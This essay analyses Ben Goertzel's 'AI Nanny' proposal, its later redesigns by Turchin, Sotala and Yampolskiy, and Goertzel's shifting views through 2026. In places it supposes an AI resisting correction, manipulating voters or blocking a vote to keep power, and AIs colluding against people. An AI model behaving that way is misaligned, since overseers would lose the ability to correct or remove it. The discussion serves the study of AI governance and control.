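Both suggestions are hard to reconcile with the nanny's design. Its mandate is to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, and a second copy of itself wouldn't be more intelligent. It also can't easily extend its own term, because that would mean modifying one of its goals. If it followed the mandate literally, it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI by the deadline, even if nobody thought that AI was safe. The deadline is meant to protect people from a permanent ruler, but in this case it could expose them to the risk that the nanny was meant to postpone.

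A new nanny that was slightly more intelligent than the old one would satisfy the mandate. Each renewal would bring a more powerful nanny, and after enough renewals people would be living under a superintelligence that nobody had decided to create. The builders could avoid this by making the nanny hand over control either to an AI that people had approved or to a replacement nanny of the same intelligence. Somebody would still have to choose between these, and most of the people choosing would have lived their whole lives under a nanny.

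They might also decide to do without a nanny. Technologies it had held back for two centuries would then become available within a few years, to people who had relied on the nanny to control those technologies. Giving up the nanny at the end of its term could be more dangerous than never having had one, which would be a strong argument for renewing it each time its term ended.

### After a mistake

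The most serious of these objections came from the critic who asked about a fatal flaw noticed only after launch and got the answer "Oops." Goertzel's plan to test the nanny before giving it much power would help only with flaws that show up while the nanny is still weak.

The design's only safeguard against later mistakes is a mandate to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful humans suggest that the nanny is misinterpreting its goals. This would help if the nanny began locking up healthy people to prevent accidental deaths. Somebody could point out that its builders hadn't meant this, and the nanny could change its behaviour without changing its goals. But the critic was asking about a flaw in the approach itself. If the builders forgot to include privacy in the nanny's goals, it could watch people in their bedrooms without misinterpreting those goals, and it could correctly reject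 their complaints on that basis.

Judges have a similar difficulty with badly written laws. A reader of Goertzel's article quoted an essay by Betsy Cooper of the *Yale Law Journal* on whether Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could help judges who call themselves new textualists. These judges interpret a law by the ordinary meaning of its words and try to keep their own values out of it. Goertzel's mandate doesn't specify whether the nanny should interpret its instructions this way. A textualist nanny would be fairly predictable, but it couldn't correct any omissions in its instructions. A nanny that looked for its builders' purpose could fill in the gaps, and might conclude that people who wanted to be safe and healthy would also have wanted privacy. But that freedom would also mean it could find a purpose that excused almost anything.

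The nanny also decides for itself who counts as intelligent and thoughtful, and how much weight to give their opinion. Suppose that it begins with a 1 per cent suspicion that it is misreading a goal. It expects people to protest 90 per cent of the time if it really is misreading the goal, and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't, because some of them will dislike what it does in any case. If they protest, an ideally rational nanny will raise its estimate to

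(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.043.

The AI Nanny has considered the protest fairly and is still more than 95 per cent sure that its own judgement is right. If it had begun with a 20 per cent suspicion that it was wrong, the same protest would have raised that figure to about 53 per cent, and it would probably have reconsidered.

Being open-minded is useful only if the builders make the nanny doubtful enough of its own judgment to begin with. If they make it too doubtful, a group with a dangerous laboratory could protest loudly and persuade the nanny not to close it. The right amount of doubt depends on how often the nanny's critics are correct, which nobody can know before it starts work. If the builders choose badly, the nanny will judge every later complaint with the wrong amount of doubt, including complaints about that choice.

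A better remedy would be to give people a power that doesn't depend on convincing the nanny. Its authority could lapse after five years unless people voted to continue it, and the terms could get longer as they gained experience. If they discovered the fatal flaw in the second year, they would have to live with it for three more years instead of 198. This would bring back the risk that people would dismiss a good nanny, and it would work only if the nanny neither prevented the vote nor manipulated the voters. The nanny would have a reason to interfere, because losing the vote would stop it from pursuing its goals. The builders would therefore have to make respect for the vote one of those goals before they switched it on.

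## Later versions of the AI Nanny

The builders of Goertzel's AI Nanny would have to get nearly everything right before switching it on. Most writers who took up his idea tried to make that easier, either by making the nanny less intelligent or by building it from a mind that people already understand.

Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Roman Yampolskiy classified the AI Nanny alongside other proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). They divided the proposals into actions society could take, such as regulating research, and external and internal constraints on an AGI. They put the nanny among the internal constraints but also listed it as a form of international mass surveillance. It fits both categories because it is an AI that must itself be made safe and a way of protecting people from other AIs.

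They took three of its faults from a 2012 paper that Goertzel wrote with J. Pitt. The nanny would have to come to power ethically, it might behave unpredictably despite its builders' best efforts, and a dramatically self-improving AGI might be easier to build. The last point can be consistent with Goertzel's 2011 view, though it looks like a retreat. He had found it "wholly implausible" that a nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AGI that keeps its friendly goals, but an AGI that improves itself without keeping its goals may be the easiest of all to build. In that case, a careless rival would probably finish before the nanny's builders.

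Sotala and Yampolskiy added that the nanny's goals would have to be precise enough for it to stop other AGIs without harming people, and that it wasn't clear how much easier this would be than writing goals for an AGI with more freedom. They concluded that the nanny "seems to have promise" but might not work, and they left it off their list of the most promising proposals, which included regulation, confining AGIs, building AIs that only answer questions, and teaching AIs human values.

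This is a little odd by their own standard. They wrote that a full solution must not only make some AGIs safe but also stop unsafe ones from doing great harm. They admitted that confinement and question-answering AIs don't meet this standard, because these methods would help a careful team but wouldn't stop a careless one. A nanny is meant to stop careless teams. They presumably preferred partial solutions that somebody could start work on.

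Their survey also contains an idea that would make a nanny easier for governments to accept. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, had suggested that machines could inspect a country's laboratories and report only treaty violations. Such a machine could see everything without revealing military secrets, which human inspectors can't promise. Governments would still need to examine it for hidden instructions as carefully as they would examine a nanny, to be sure that it reported nothing else.

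### One AI, many AIs or none

Alexey Turchin, who works for a life-extension foundation in Moscow, has done more than anyone else in this literature to redesign the nanny. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) first distinguished local solutions from global ones. A local solution makes one AI safe. A company's method for controlling its own AI is local because another company can ignore it. A global solution ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous.

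They sorted the global solutions into four groups by how many advanced AIs would exist in the end. In the first, there are none, because people have banned the technology or made it impossible to build, for instance by closing the chip factories (about 200, by their count). They rejected this as unethical, because people would lose the benefits of AI, and as ineffective, because the pressure to build it is so strong. In the second, the first powerful AI prevents all the others. In the third, many AIs police each other. In the fourth, humans become part of the AI through brain implants or by having their minds copied into computers, so there is no separate machine to control.

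Goertzel's nanny belongs with the solutions that use one AI, but Turchin and colleagues used "AI Nanny" for almost anything that could do the same job, so nannies appear in other groups too. A single copied human mind could be a nanny, and a network of AIs that watch each other might gradually become one. Turchin and colleagues expected a nanny to lead to a future they called "better now", in which civilisation stays much as it is but with less disease, ageing and crime. They ranked this above a world without AI and below the "infinite good" of a superintelligence that really shared human values. Goertzel would probably agree with this ranking, since he wanted the nanny only until people could have something better.

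The main attraction of using many AIs is that no single mistake is fatal. Like an immune system, the network would turn the combined intelligence of its members against any one that went wrong. Suppose each AI has a 10 per cent chance of having dangerous goals, independently of the others. If there are five, and any three can overrule the other two, the chance that most of them are dangerous is only about 0.9 per cent. But Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that a network doesn't help if most of its members have the same flaw. Five AIs that learned from similar data by similar methods would probably share their mistakes, which would bring the risk back up towards 10 per cent. They might also join forces against people instead of policing each other.

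Turchin and colleagues objected that Goertzel's proposal doesn't solve the problem of how the nanny would gain power over the world. They thought most countries might join peacefully and force the rest to follow, much as the nuclear powers pressure states that try to build their own bombs. This would need something like a world government, which they considered unlikely unless a disaster came first, such as a computer virus with AI abilities that wrecked infrastructure in many countries.

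They also mentioned a more original, commercial route. A company could sell a cheap, limited "robotic brain" that did almost everything people wanted from an AI. Few customers would then have any reason to build their own, and the same brain would be running nearly everywhere, ready to act as a nanny without anyone having to conquer anybody. But a government that wanted a military advantage would hardly be satisfied with a product its rivals could also buy, and such governments are the builders a nanny most needs to stop.

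They described four levels of nanny. The first and simplest is a surveillance system with little intelligence, which enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second is an AI built by an international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and its ability comes from enormous stores of data. The third is a network of narrow AIs that act as police, and the fourth and highest is Goertzel's nanny.

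They thought the data-driven nanny would be fairly safe because it would rely more on recorded solutions than on reasoning, its many opaque neural networks would make it hard for the nanny to improve itself, and it would be too big to escape onto the internet. But if the networks are too opaque for the nanny to improve, its inspectors will also struggle to understand them well enough to trust them. Its size would keep it from escaping only while few computers could hold it.

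Turchin redesigned the nanny because he considered Goertzel's version a superintelligence. In a working draft, Turchin, in *First human upload as AI Nanny*, listed what nobody knows how to do:

- create such an AI at all;
- give it human values;
- control even a mild superintelligence;
- get the whole world to accept a nanny without a war;
- stop the nanny from improving itself or drawing wrong conclusions from its goals.

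He relied here on the argument, also made by Muehlhauser and Salamon, that a nanny raises most of the problems of Friendly AI. He admitted that the published argument was shorter than he had expected and that Goertzel's own article gave a better account of the possible replies. Four of the items on his list concern the machine, and a less intelligent machine might avoid or reduce them. The other is getting the world to accept a nanny, and governments could object just as strongly to a less intelligent one.

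### A nanny made of narrow AI

Turchin began *Narrow AI Nanny* by arguing that AGI must both exist and not exist. By ordinary safety standards, nobody should build one, just as engineers don't build a reactor if they can't predict its chain reaction. Yet he thought that only a powerful AI could stop other people from building AGI, or protect the world from engineered diseases. This framing comes from TRIZ, a method of invention in which engineers look for the contradiction at the centre of a problem and then design around it.

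His solution was to keep the power but leave out the general intelligence. A narrow AI can be far better than people at finding patterns in phone records or recognising faces without being able to do anything else. With enough data, computers and money, several such systems might do the work of an AI Nanny.

Turchin then asked who would be likely to do this. His answer was that a nuclear superpower's intelligence service would gain a lead in narrow AI, use it to dominate other countries, and set up a worldwide "AI police". The service would then ban advanced AI research or let it continue slowly along some safe path. Turchin wrote that this plan "is not what we recommend" and that there was nothing good about it, and presented it as what a hypothetical rational agent would do. He would have preferred all countries to set up a United Nations committee on global risks, but expected this only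 after a fright such as a pandemic or an approaching asteroid, and thought even the committee would need AI police.

The police would first identify every research centre and researcher able to build a dangerous AI, and install monitoring equipment in the centres. They would also look for early signs of trouble, which Turchin compared to smoke. His example was software that New Orleans police used to pick out likely criminals from their social network activity, so that officers could watch them more closely.

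A laboratory building AGI in secret might still buy thousands of chips, use as much electricity as a small town and hire well-known scientists who suddenly stopped publishing. Software could put these clues together and alert an officer, and the state could then raid the laboratory. Turchin says little about the raid, but a state that had already taken over the world could presumably carry one out.

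Recognising the crime of building a superintelligence would be harder, because software learns to spot burglars from records of past burglaries and nobody has a record of a superintelligence being built. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Goertzel and Pitt had argued that nobody has drawn a clear line between narrow AI and AGI. The police would probably need a rule based on something measurable, such as the amount of computation. They would then be enforcing a limit much like the one Aguirre later proposed, but with far more surveillance.

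This version removes most of the machine-related problems on Turchin's list. The software has no goals of its own that somebody could specify wrongly, and no reason to resist correction. Goertzel's answer to a fatal flaw noticed a week after the start was "Oops," but the operators of this version could fix it.

But the operators do have goals. Goertzel's nanny would at least be strongly inhibited from doing what a strong majority of people would oppose. An intelligence service that had just conquered the world would have no such inhibition, and nobody would be left to restrain it. Turchin recognised this and warned of a totalitarian world government, of corrupt officials who kept the profits and left others to bear the losses, and of terrorism by people trying to overthrow them. He also thought that a state that took over the world this way would more likely be pursuing nationalist or sectarian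 aims than trying to prevent superintelligence.

Turchin wanted police with no blind spots, but noted that a very centralised system often has a blind spot at its centre. This is a serious weakness, because the agency running the police would have the best computers, the most data and many of the best researchers. Somebody would be most likely to build a forbidden AGI there, and nobody would be inspecting it. He suggested a decentralised system in which everybody could watch everybody else, but it is hard to see why rulers who had gained power through secrecy would agree to that.

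The takeover itself could cause the sort of disaster that a nanny is meant to prevent. Turchin thought that a lead based on narrow AI might last no more than a year. That would leave a government about a year to install its police in every important laboratory in the world. He also thought that a state that overestimated its lead could start a world war, and a government that was 80 per cent sure of its lead would still have a one in five chance of being wrong.

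People would get much less in return for this than Goertzel promised. Narrow AI could help doctors, but the police would have no mandate to end disease or scarcity. Turchin also saw that a world government with only narrow AI might fail to foresee new dangers, while one that developed more advanced AI would again face the problem of controlling it.

Goertzel assumed that narrow AI was advancing while AGI lagged behind. That was reasonable when he wrote, but the most capable systems are now general-purpose models that write programs, interpret images and answer questions on almost any subject. A state that wanted the best policing software today would probably adapt one of these models. Each improvement would bring the software closer to the kind of AI it was supposed to prevent.

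### A nanny made from a human mind

Turchin's other replacement keeps the general intelligence but creates it by uploading a human, which means scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run a working copy of the mind on a computer. Turchin argued that AI is hard to control because a weak agent gives orders to a strong one with very different values. He thought most of this difficulty disappears if the AI is itself a human being, because it already has human values and common sense.

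He also expected an upload to be bad at improving itself. He estimated its size at 10¹⁵ bytes, with no tidy design, and the person inside would have only an ordinary human working memory for understanding it. Its builders could run it 1,000 times faster, but he thought this would improve its performance only by about the logarithm of 1,000, which is three in base 10 or about seven if he meant the natural logarithm.

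That seems too low for a nanny's purposes. If the nanny discovered a laboratory that was three months from completing an AGI, an upload at that speed would have 250 subjective years to think about it. Over the 200 years that Goertzel proposed, it would experience 200,000 years. The claim that people know how humans go wrong is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody knows what even a few centuries of continuous life would do to a human mind.

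Turchin imagined the upload working as the operating system of most of the world's computers, so it could see what people were running. It could refuse to run a dangerous program or stop one already running. It could also judge doubtful cases with a human understanding of context, which narrow AI lacks. Suppose a surveillance system raises eight million false alarms and each takes a person an hour to check. One upload working day and night at 1,000 times human speed would need about 333 days, and 100 copies would need a little over three days. But Turchin also expected the first uploads to need the biggest supercomputers, so for a long time there might be only one copy, running slowly.

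Turchin described the ideal person to upload as someone selfless, with years of training in science and moral philosophy, who didn't mind being copied and would agree to die so that others could scan their brain. The reward would be immortality, some form of global power, and eternal fame or hatred. He knew of no such person, and he warned that anybody who looked ideal might be a psychopath.

The search could go wrong because some ambitious people can pretend to be selfless. Suppose that 10,000 people apply, of whom 10 are selfless and 100 are ambitious people pretending to be. If only these 110 pass the interviews, 100 of those who pass are pretending. The offer of global power would attract more people like them, and a better test would mainly select those who are better at pretending.

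Turchin suggested a council of several different uploaded minds, which would be safer than one ruler. Copies of the same person would be a poor substitute because they would tend to share the same weaknesses and mistakes. He also proposed surrounding the upload with narrow AI that would record its thoughts, regulate its emotions, reward useful behaviour and watch for mental illness. But whoever ran these systems could adjust the upload's anger, fear and rewards, so it wouldn't really be independent. Good operators might keep the upload sane, while bad ones would have a very intelligent servant, and in both cases the operators and the upload would be two separate agents again.

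Turchin noted that the upload could feel like a prisoner or a slave, and that people are prone to revolt. He also raised ethical concerns about enslaving a human being, and listed the tendency to abuse power among the human traits that don't suit a nanny. Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed a different plan, in which a group of uploads would work on AI safety at great speed. They thought the group might have "tremendous power" and would have to be extremely trustworthy. Elsewhere, they observed that the problem of making a safe human being is also unsolved.

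The technology for uploading a person is a long way off. Turchin wrote that after 30 years scientists still couldn't properly model a nematode worm's tiny nervous system, although they knew all its connections. As short cuts, he suggested copying what each part of the brain does without copying how, or adjusting a general model of the mind until it behaved like a particular person. But he admitted that a simple and effective model of the brain would be the kind of universal AI he was trying to avoid. A program that behaved like a kind person might also be only an imitation, without the human values that were the reason for using an upload.

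Still, the upload has one advantage over the other two nannies. Its builders could test it slowly, in conversation, with some idea of what a normal answer sounds like. Turchin thought an upload wouldn't kill everyone the first time someone ran it, so people could correct its faults as they found them. Goertzel worried that the designers of a brain-like AGI might not understand it. Turchin replied that people know human minds much better than any other kind of general intelligence, since no other kind existed.

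### The versions side by side

| Version | Intelligence | Who controls it | Duration | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Somewhat above human | Nobody, once it is running | Up to 200 years in the 2011 design | It misreads its goals and resists correction |
| Data-driven nanny of Turchin and colleagues | Vast knowledge, weaker reasoning | An international project | No term | Inspectors can't understand it |
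| *Narrow AI Nanny* | Superhuman at particular tasks only | The state that took power | No term | World war or permanent despotism |
| Turchin's uploaded human | Human, but possibly much faster | Its operators, or the upload itself | No term | One person has vast power |

Only Goertzel said when his nanny should step down. The other proposals could perhaps use the same date, but it would be harder to meet, because officials and uploaded people might want to keep their power, while a machine with the goal of handing over control has a reason to do it. Turchin mentioned that most people would prefer not to be switched off when their task is finished.

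The two versions Turchin worked out most fully also depend on each other. He concluded that the route through uploads would be much safer if people had plenty of time, and that the main question was how to gain that time. Gaining time is the purpose of a nanny, so an uploaded nanny would probably need another nanny to protect the world while people learned to build it. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, he suggested that the narrow version might come first and make the uploaded one possible. In that case, the state that had taken over the world would choose whom to upload, and would probably choose somebody loyal.

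## Goertzel's views before and since

While Turchin and others were redesigning the AI Nanny, Goertzel kept trying to build AGI openly and as fast as he could. By 2026 he wanted to run AGI on a worldwide network that nobody owned or controlled, which sounds like the opposite of a nanny. This later work doesn't by itself show that he changed his mind, because he had also favoured open and rapid development before he proposed the nanny.

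### One option among three

Goertzel had thought about a guardian for the singularity since at least February 2004, when *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) contrasted an "AI Buddha" with an "AI Big Brother" and gave one chapter to "Singularity Stewardship". The nanny itself appears in a blog post from October 2010, six months before the interview with Anissimov. IEET republished the post.

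Goertzel wrote the post to explain why he rejected the Singularity Institute's Scary Idea about AGI without proven friendliness. The institute had helped to fund OpenCog in 2008, and by his account he never directed any research there except OpenCog, despite his title of director of research. He had seen no clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he assembled one from four claims he had heard:

1. A mind picked at random would very probably not be friendly to humans.
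2. Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself explosively, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AGI was provably friendly to begin with, such an explosion will probably produce a mind that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He found the first claim reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the others. He thought human values were fairly robust because they had kept changing and had survived. He expected no intelligence explosion until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and thought progress to that point would be somewhat gradual. Someone who gave the last three claims an even chance each, and treated them as independent, would put the danger at one in eight. That is far from almost certain, but high enough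 to be a reason for wanting an AI Nanny.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would rest on present-day physics, which scientists keep revising, and someone would first have to define "friendly" as an exact goal. He proposed instead to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then choose to create a superhuman AI, pause AGI development, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everybody.

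In 2010 the nanny was one of three possible choices at the end of research that had hardly begun, and a year later Goertzel presented it as a proposal and argued for it. A pause is an odd item on the list, because he also wrote that the human race "is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". He was also impatient for AGI. When a commenter compared building unproven AGI to committing the Holocaust, he replied that people who avoided building beneficial AGI out of speculative fear were "killing my grandma", since AGI could help to cure her diseases.

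Hurrying towards AGI is consistent with wanting an AI Nanny, because the nanny is itself an AGI that somebody has to build. The nanny would delay the next step, from AGI to superintelligence.

### Setting the nanny aside

In February 2012, a month after he and Muehlhauser began their dialogue, Goertzel published *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* with his OpenCog colleague Joel Pitt. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) looked for a course between holding AGI back and rushing ahead recklessly. They thought nobody could guarantee a friendly AGI, but that its builders could improve the odds by teaching it ethics in stages, as parents teach a child, giving it stable goals, and keeping it in close contact with people while it improved itself.

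The nanny appears under the eighth of the nine ways, which is to let the technology and the theory of its ethics advance together. This version has no 200-year limit and no mandate to end disease or scarcity. It gives up control once people understand AGI and its ethics well enough. It also has no inclination toward "radical self-modification or reproduction". Having no inclination to reproduce closes the loophole that let the 2011 nanny build its own successor.

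Goertzel and Pitt saw no reason in principle why such a nanny couldn't succeed. But they raised the doubts that Sotala and Yampolskiy later repeated, and they imagined a race in which one team used OpenCog to build a nanny while another copied the same code to launch a singularity quickly. A reader of the 2011 article had asked how open-source AGI could be compatible with central control, and Goertzel now described that problem without solving it. He and Pitt then turned to the ninth way, developing advanced AGI "sooner not later".

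Starting early is less reckless than it sounds, because the same ideas produce slower progress on slow computers, which gives the field more time to notice its mistakes. If computing speed doubles every two years, an experiment that takes a week now will take about five hours in ten years. Starting early is another way to gain time for ethics, and it doesn't require anyone to police the world. But it works only while computers are slow, so the argument was reasonable in 2012 and gives little support to acceleration in 2026, when Goertzel expects human-level AGI in about three years.

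The paper also explains much more fully than the 2011 article why he thought governments wouldn't ban AGI. He and Pitt imagined an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that human-level AGI was possible. Before that moment, there would be no clear line between narrow AI and AGI, so a ban would have to cover useful products. An official would have to decide how clever a video-game character could be, or stop a hedge-fund programmer from replacing an approved statistical method with a better one. After it, AGI would look so valuable that some countries would keep developing it while others negotiated. A failed ban might be worse than no ban, because it would leave the work to the countries that cared least about ethics.

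Events have so far matched the second half of this forecast. In 2026 Goertzel said that the people who controlled the money had only started to try seriously after the shock of ChatGPT, which is close to what he had meant by a Sputnik moment. They responded with investment rather than a ban. The first half has held up less well, since Aguirre's limits on computing power draw a line that an official could measure. Goertzel and Pitt also thought that monitoring AGI development would be "next to impossible". If they were right, inspections wouldn't be enough, and an AI Nanny would need all the surveillance that the 2011 design gives it.

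### The nanny and the open-ended mind

Three years after setting the nanny aside, Goertzel defended it again in *Superintelligence*, a long essay on Bostrom's book of that name (Goertzel 2015). He complained that Bostrom played up the danger of AGI and played down other dangers. He repeated almost word for word his premise that destruction was getting easier. He wrote that intelligence agencies collected more video and audio than they could usefully scan, and he wasn't sure how much narrow AI would help them. He thought AGI was not very likely to kill everyone and was quite likely to save people from terrorists with advanced weapons.

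Goertzel wrote that stopping all dangerous technology would take a global police state, which would be very difficult, ethically questionable and probably ineffective. In the next paragraph he recommended a temporary AGI nanny and admitted that it would be "a kind of 'police state'". He thought compassion, the end of scarcity and the rational pursuit of a good singularity would make it very different from the police states of history. This addresses the ethical objection, but not the difficulty or the probable ineffectiveness. He called the argument "certainly not bulletproof" but thought it had fewer and smaller holes than Bostrom's.

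He also suggested that a nanny might emerge more or less by itself, as people across the internet used AI to watch one another for their own reasons. Nobody would have to seize power to install it, but because its goals would not have been written by anyone, it would have no duty to step down and no inhibition against doing what most people opposed.

The rest of the essay is much harder to reconcile with the AI Nanny proposal. Bostrom had imagined governments entrusting AGI to a small, isolated group of scientists, perhaps even one person. This alarmed Goertzel, who quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye calling it "the highway to tyranny" because people with guns and money would control the chosen few. The same people could also try to control the builders of an AI Nanny. Goertzel preferred open-source development, which he expected to produce several AGIs that would have to coordinate,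 and he guessed that this would prevent disaster better than a single project would.

His view of goals had also changed. Following David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, two researchers in Brussels, he now regarded intelligence as open-ended, meaning that a mind keeps revising its goals as it grows, as a child does. The goals that programmers gave an OpenCog system might only help get its own intelligence "off the ground". He also argued that in a struggle between powerful AGIs, those that insisted on keeping their original goals would probably lose to those that didn't, whereas the nanny he proposed in 2011 would have to keep its goals and still win.

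Goertzel could reply that he was writing mainly about minds vastly smarter than people, and that a nanny would never become one. That defence would be fair if builders could keep an intelligence at a chosen level, but he wrote that however much people try to close off an intelligence's routes of development, "it is going to open them up anyway".

### Decentralised AGI

From 2017 Goertzel developed AGI software at SingularityNET, a company that later joined other blockchain projects in the ASI Alliance. The alliance was building a worldwide network of computers on which AGI could run with no central owner. In May 2024 Goertzel published a post titled *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*, and in October 2025 he replied to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. In the reply he recalled that Yudkowsky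 had visited his company in New York in 2000 to persuade the staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety, an argument the two were still having 25 years later.

Goertzel explained his current position in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a two-hour debate with Liron Shapira in 2026. Shapira, who runs the programme Doom Debates, is much more pessimistic than his guest. Goertzel expected human-level AGI in 2029, give or take a few years, and significantly superhuman AGI six to 12 months later. He thought the second step would take that long only because a sensible AGI would be cautious about altering itself.

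When asked for the probability of doom, Goertzel joked that it was "π percent". He thought nobody had a rational way to estimate it, though 0.0001 per cent felt too low to him with so many nuclear weapons in untrustworthy hands. Shapira pointed out that the answer matters, because even dangerous AI may be worth a try if civilisation will probably destroy itself anyway, but people have time to be careful if it will probably survive the century.

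A rough calculation supports Shapira. If the chance of catastrophe without AGI is 10 per cent by 2100, spread evenly over the years, waiting ten years for AGI carries a risk of about 1.4 per cent. If the chance is 80 per cent, the same wait carries a risk of nearly 20 per cent. A ten-year delay that makes AGI 5 percentage points safer is worthwhile in the first case but a mistake in the second. Goertzel declined to choose between figures like these, so his case for speed lacks a necessary estimate of the risk without AGI, much as his case for the nanny lacked an estimate of the harm from a failed attempt.

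Shapira then offered him an imaginary dial that would halve the time everybody needed for their next breakthrough. Goertzel would have preferred a dial that helped only the right projects, but he said he would turn this one up. He believed that his group would reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government, and that it would still do so if everyone went twice as fast. If he is wrong about that, turning up the dial would help the people he trusts least get AGI sooner. Even if he is right, he would have half as long to finish the system of compassionate goals, which his team had not yet built into its experimental agents.

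Those agents also show how far he had moved from the 2011 design. One of them, OmegaClaw, can rewrite its own program while talking to its user. It sometimes disabled itself by mistake or badly misunderstood what people wanted, so the team made it test changes on a copy first. Goertzel said that much of its ability came from its internet connection. The nanny was supposed to be strongly inhibited from changing itself quickly, but he now wanted to learn about safety from a machine that changes itself all the time. This is still roughly his 2010 plan to study early AGIs before anyone chose between superintelligence, a pause and a nanny. But if superintelligence follows AGI within a year, humanity will have very little time to choose.

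Goertzel's alternative to a nanny is a balance among many AGIs. He expects superintelligences to join in a "mindplex", a word Yudkowsky invented for him for something between a single mind and a society. He argued that minds that share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than minds that hide things and compete. That may be true, but it doesn't make them kind to people, and he agreed that a mindplex could be malevolent.

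The balance is most doubtful in the months before there are any superintelligences. Goertzel and Pitt had admitted in 2012 that a society of AGIs offers no protection if one member suddenly pulls far ahead. In the debate, Goertzel estimated that an AGI could make itself ten to 100 times more efficient just by rewriting its software. If it did this at a steady rate over six months, it would be three to ten times more efficient than a rival that started three months later. A large group of rivals could perhaps still restrain it if they noticed in time and agreed to act together.

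Goertzel thought the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence was the most dangerous, because people would try to use AGIs for their own ends. An AI Nanny would keep the world in that period for up to two centuries. In 2011 he thought this was safe because one machine would be in charge and would obey nobody, but by 2026 he was more worried about who would own the machine.

### What became of the five premises

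Goertzel still holds most of the premises behind his case for a nanny. He said nothing in the debate to suggest that people could halt technology, and he called the idea of a benevolent, democratic world government managing the pace of AGI pleasant science fiction. He still thinks destruction is getting easier, and asked what weapons scientists might invent by 2040 with the help of a much later version of ChatGPT. He neither repeated nor retracted the premise that people are becoming less able to monitor technology, which he had supported in 2012 and 2015. His dislike of long restraints on technology has grown, since he now objects to quite short ones too.

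The premise that a nanny is significantly easier to build than a good singularity has held up worst. In 2011 Goertzel thought Friendly AI needed astounding breakthroughs. In 2026 he said that making a beneficial and compassionate AGI was probably no harder than other major feats of engineering, and compared it to bringing up children. He thought the main obstacle was that companies and governments spent their money pursuing profit and military power. The task had become easier partly because he had lowered the standard and no longer asked for a proof. But if decent engineering and a good upbringing are enough, there is little reason to build a nanny first.

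His mathematical work supports the same conclusion. He told Shapira he had convinced himself that a sufficiently intelligent AGI with good goals would probably keep them as it modified itself, because it could simulate the results of each change before making it. He couldn't show this for a system only about as intelligent as a human. In 2011, by contrast, he had trusted a mildly superhuman machine more than a superintelligence, because people could hope to understand it. The new result doesn't quite contradict the old view, since a nanny isn't supposed to modify itself much, but it makes stopping near human-level intelligence look less attractive.

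Goertzel's case for a nanny also depended on having no better option. His view has changed most on this point, as he now prefers decentralised AGI. He has also lost one of his reasons for thinking that governments could install a nanny together. In 2011 he saw the world moving towards greater unity, but in 2026 he said geopolitics was not going that way and he didn't see how it would in the next few years.

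### Has he rejected it?

The best evidence that he has comes from a moment in the debate when a nanny would have been the obvious thing to mention. Goertzel was describing the dangerous period after the first AGI, and named two possibilities: many groups around the world, each with an AGI, or Trump, Xi and Putin each controlling a big one. "These seem to be the options on hand," he said. The only form of global control he mentioned was a world government, which he dismissed as science fiction. He didn't mention a nanny anywhere in the debate. He also objected to fixing the values of one part of society in 2026 inside a very powerful system that could never change them, and the nanny's inhibition against modifying its goals would do that. A working nanny would also have to shut down his own network, since the network's purpose is to let AGI run where nobody can control it.

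On the other hand, Goertzel has been silent about the nanny before. *Nine Ways* drops the idea after three paragraphs, and three years later he was defending it against Bostrom. Shapira never asked him about it. He had also never been an enthusiast. In 2011 he offered it as "one possible solution" and didn't present his article as a call to start building. Since he recommended the nanny reluctantly, for lack of a better option, he could have stopped when he found one, without deciding that his original argument was wrong. He also called a rational world government a pleasant idea, so his complaint was that nobody would create one soon.

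He has therefore explicitly changed his mind about international politics, and he has also changed it, without saying so, about whether a nanny is worth pursuing now. If the great powers unexpectedly agreed to cooperate, the first objection would disappear and he might take up the idea again. But he would have to explain how anybody could keep a mind only slightly above the human level for 200 years, because he told Shapira that people won't succeed in keeping an AI "within certain rails", even one designed never to grow.
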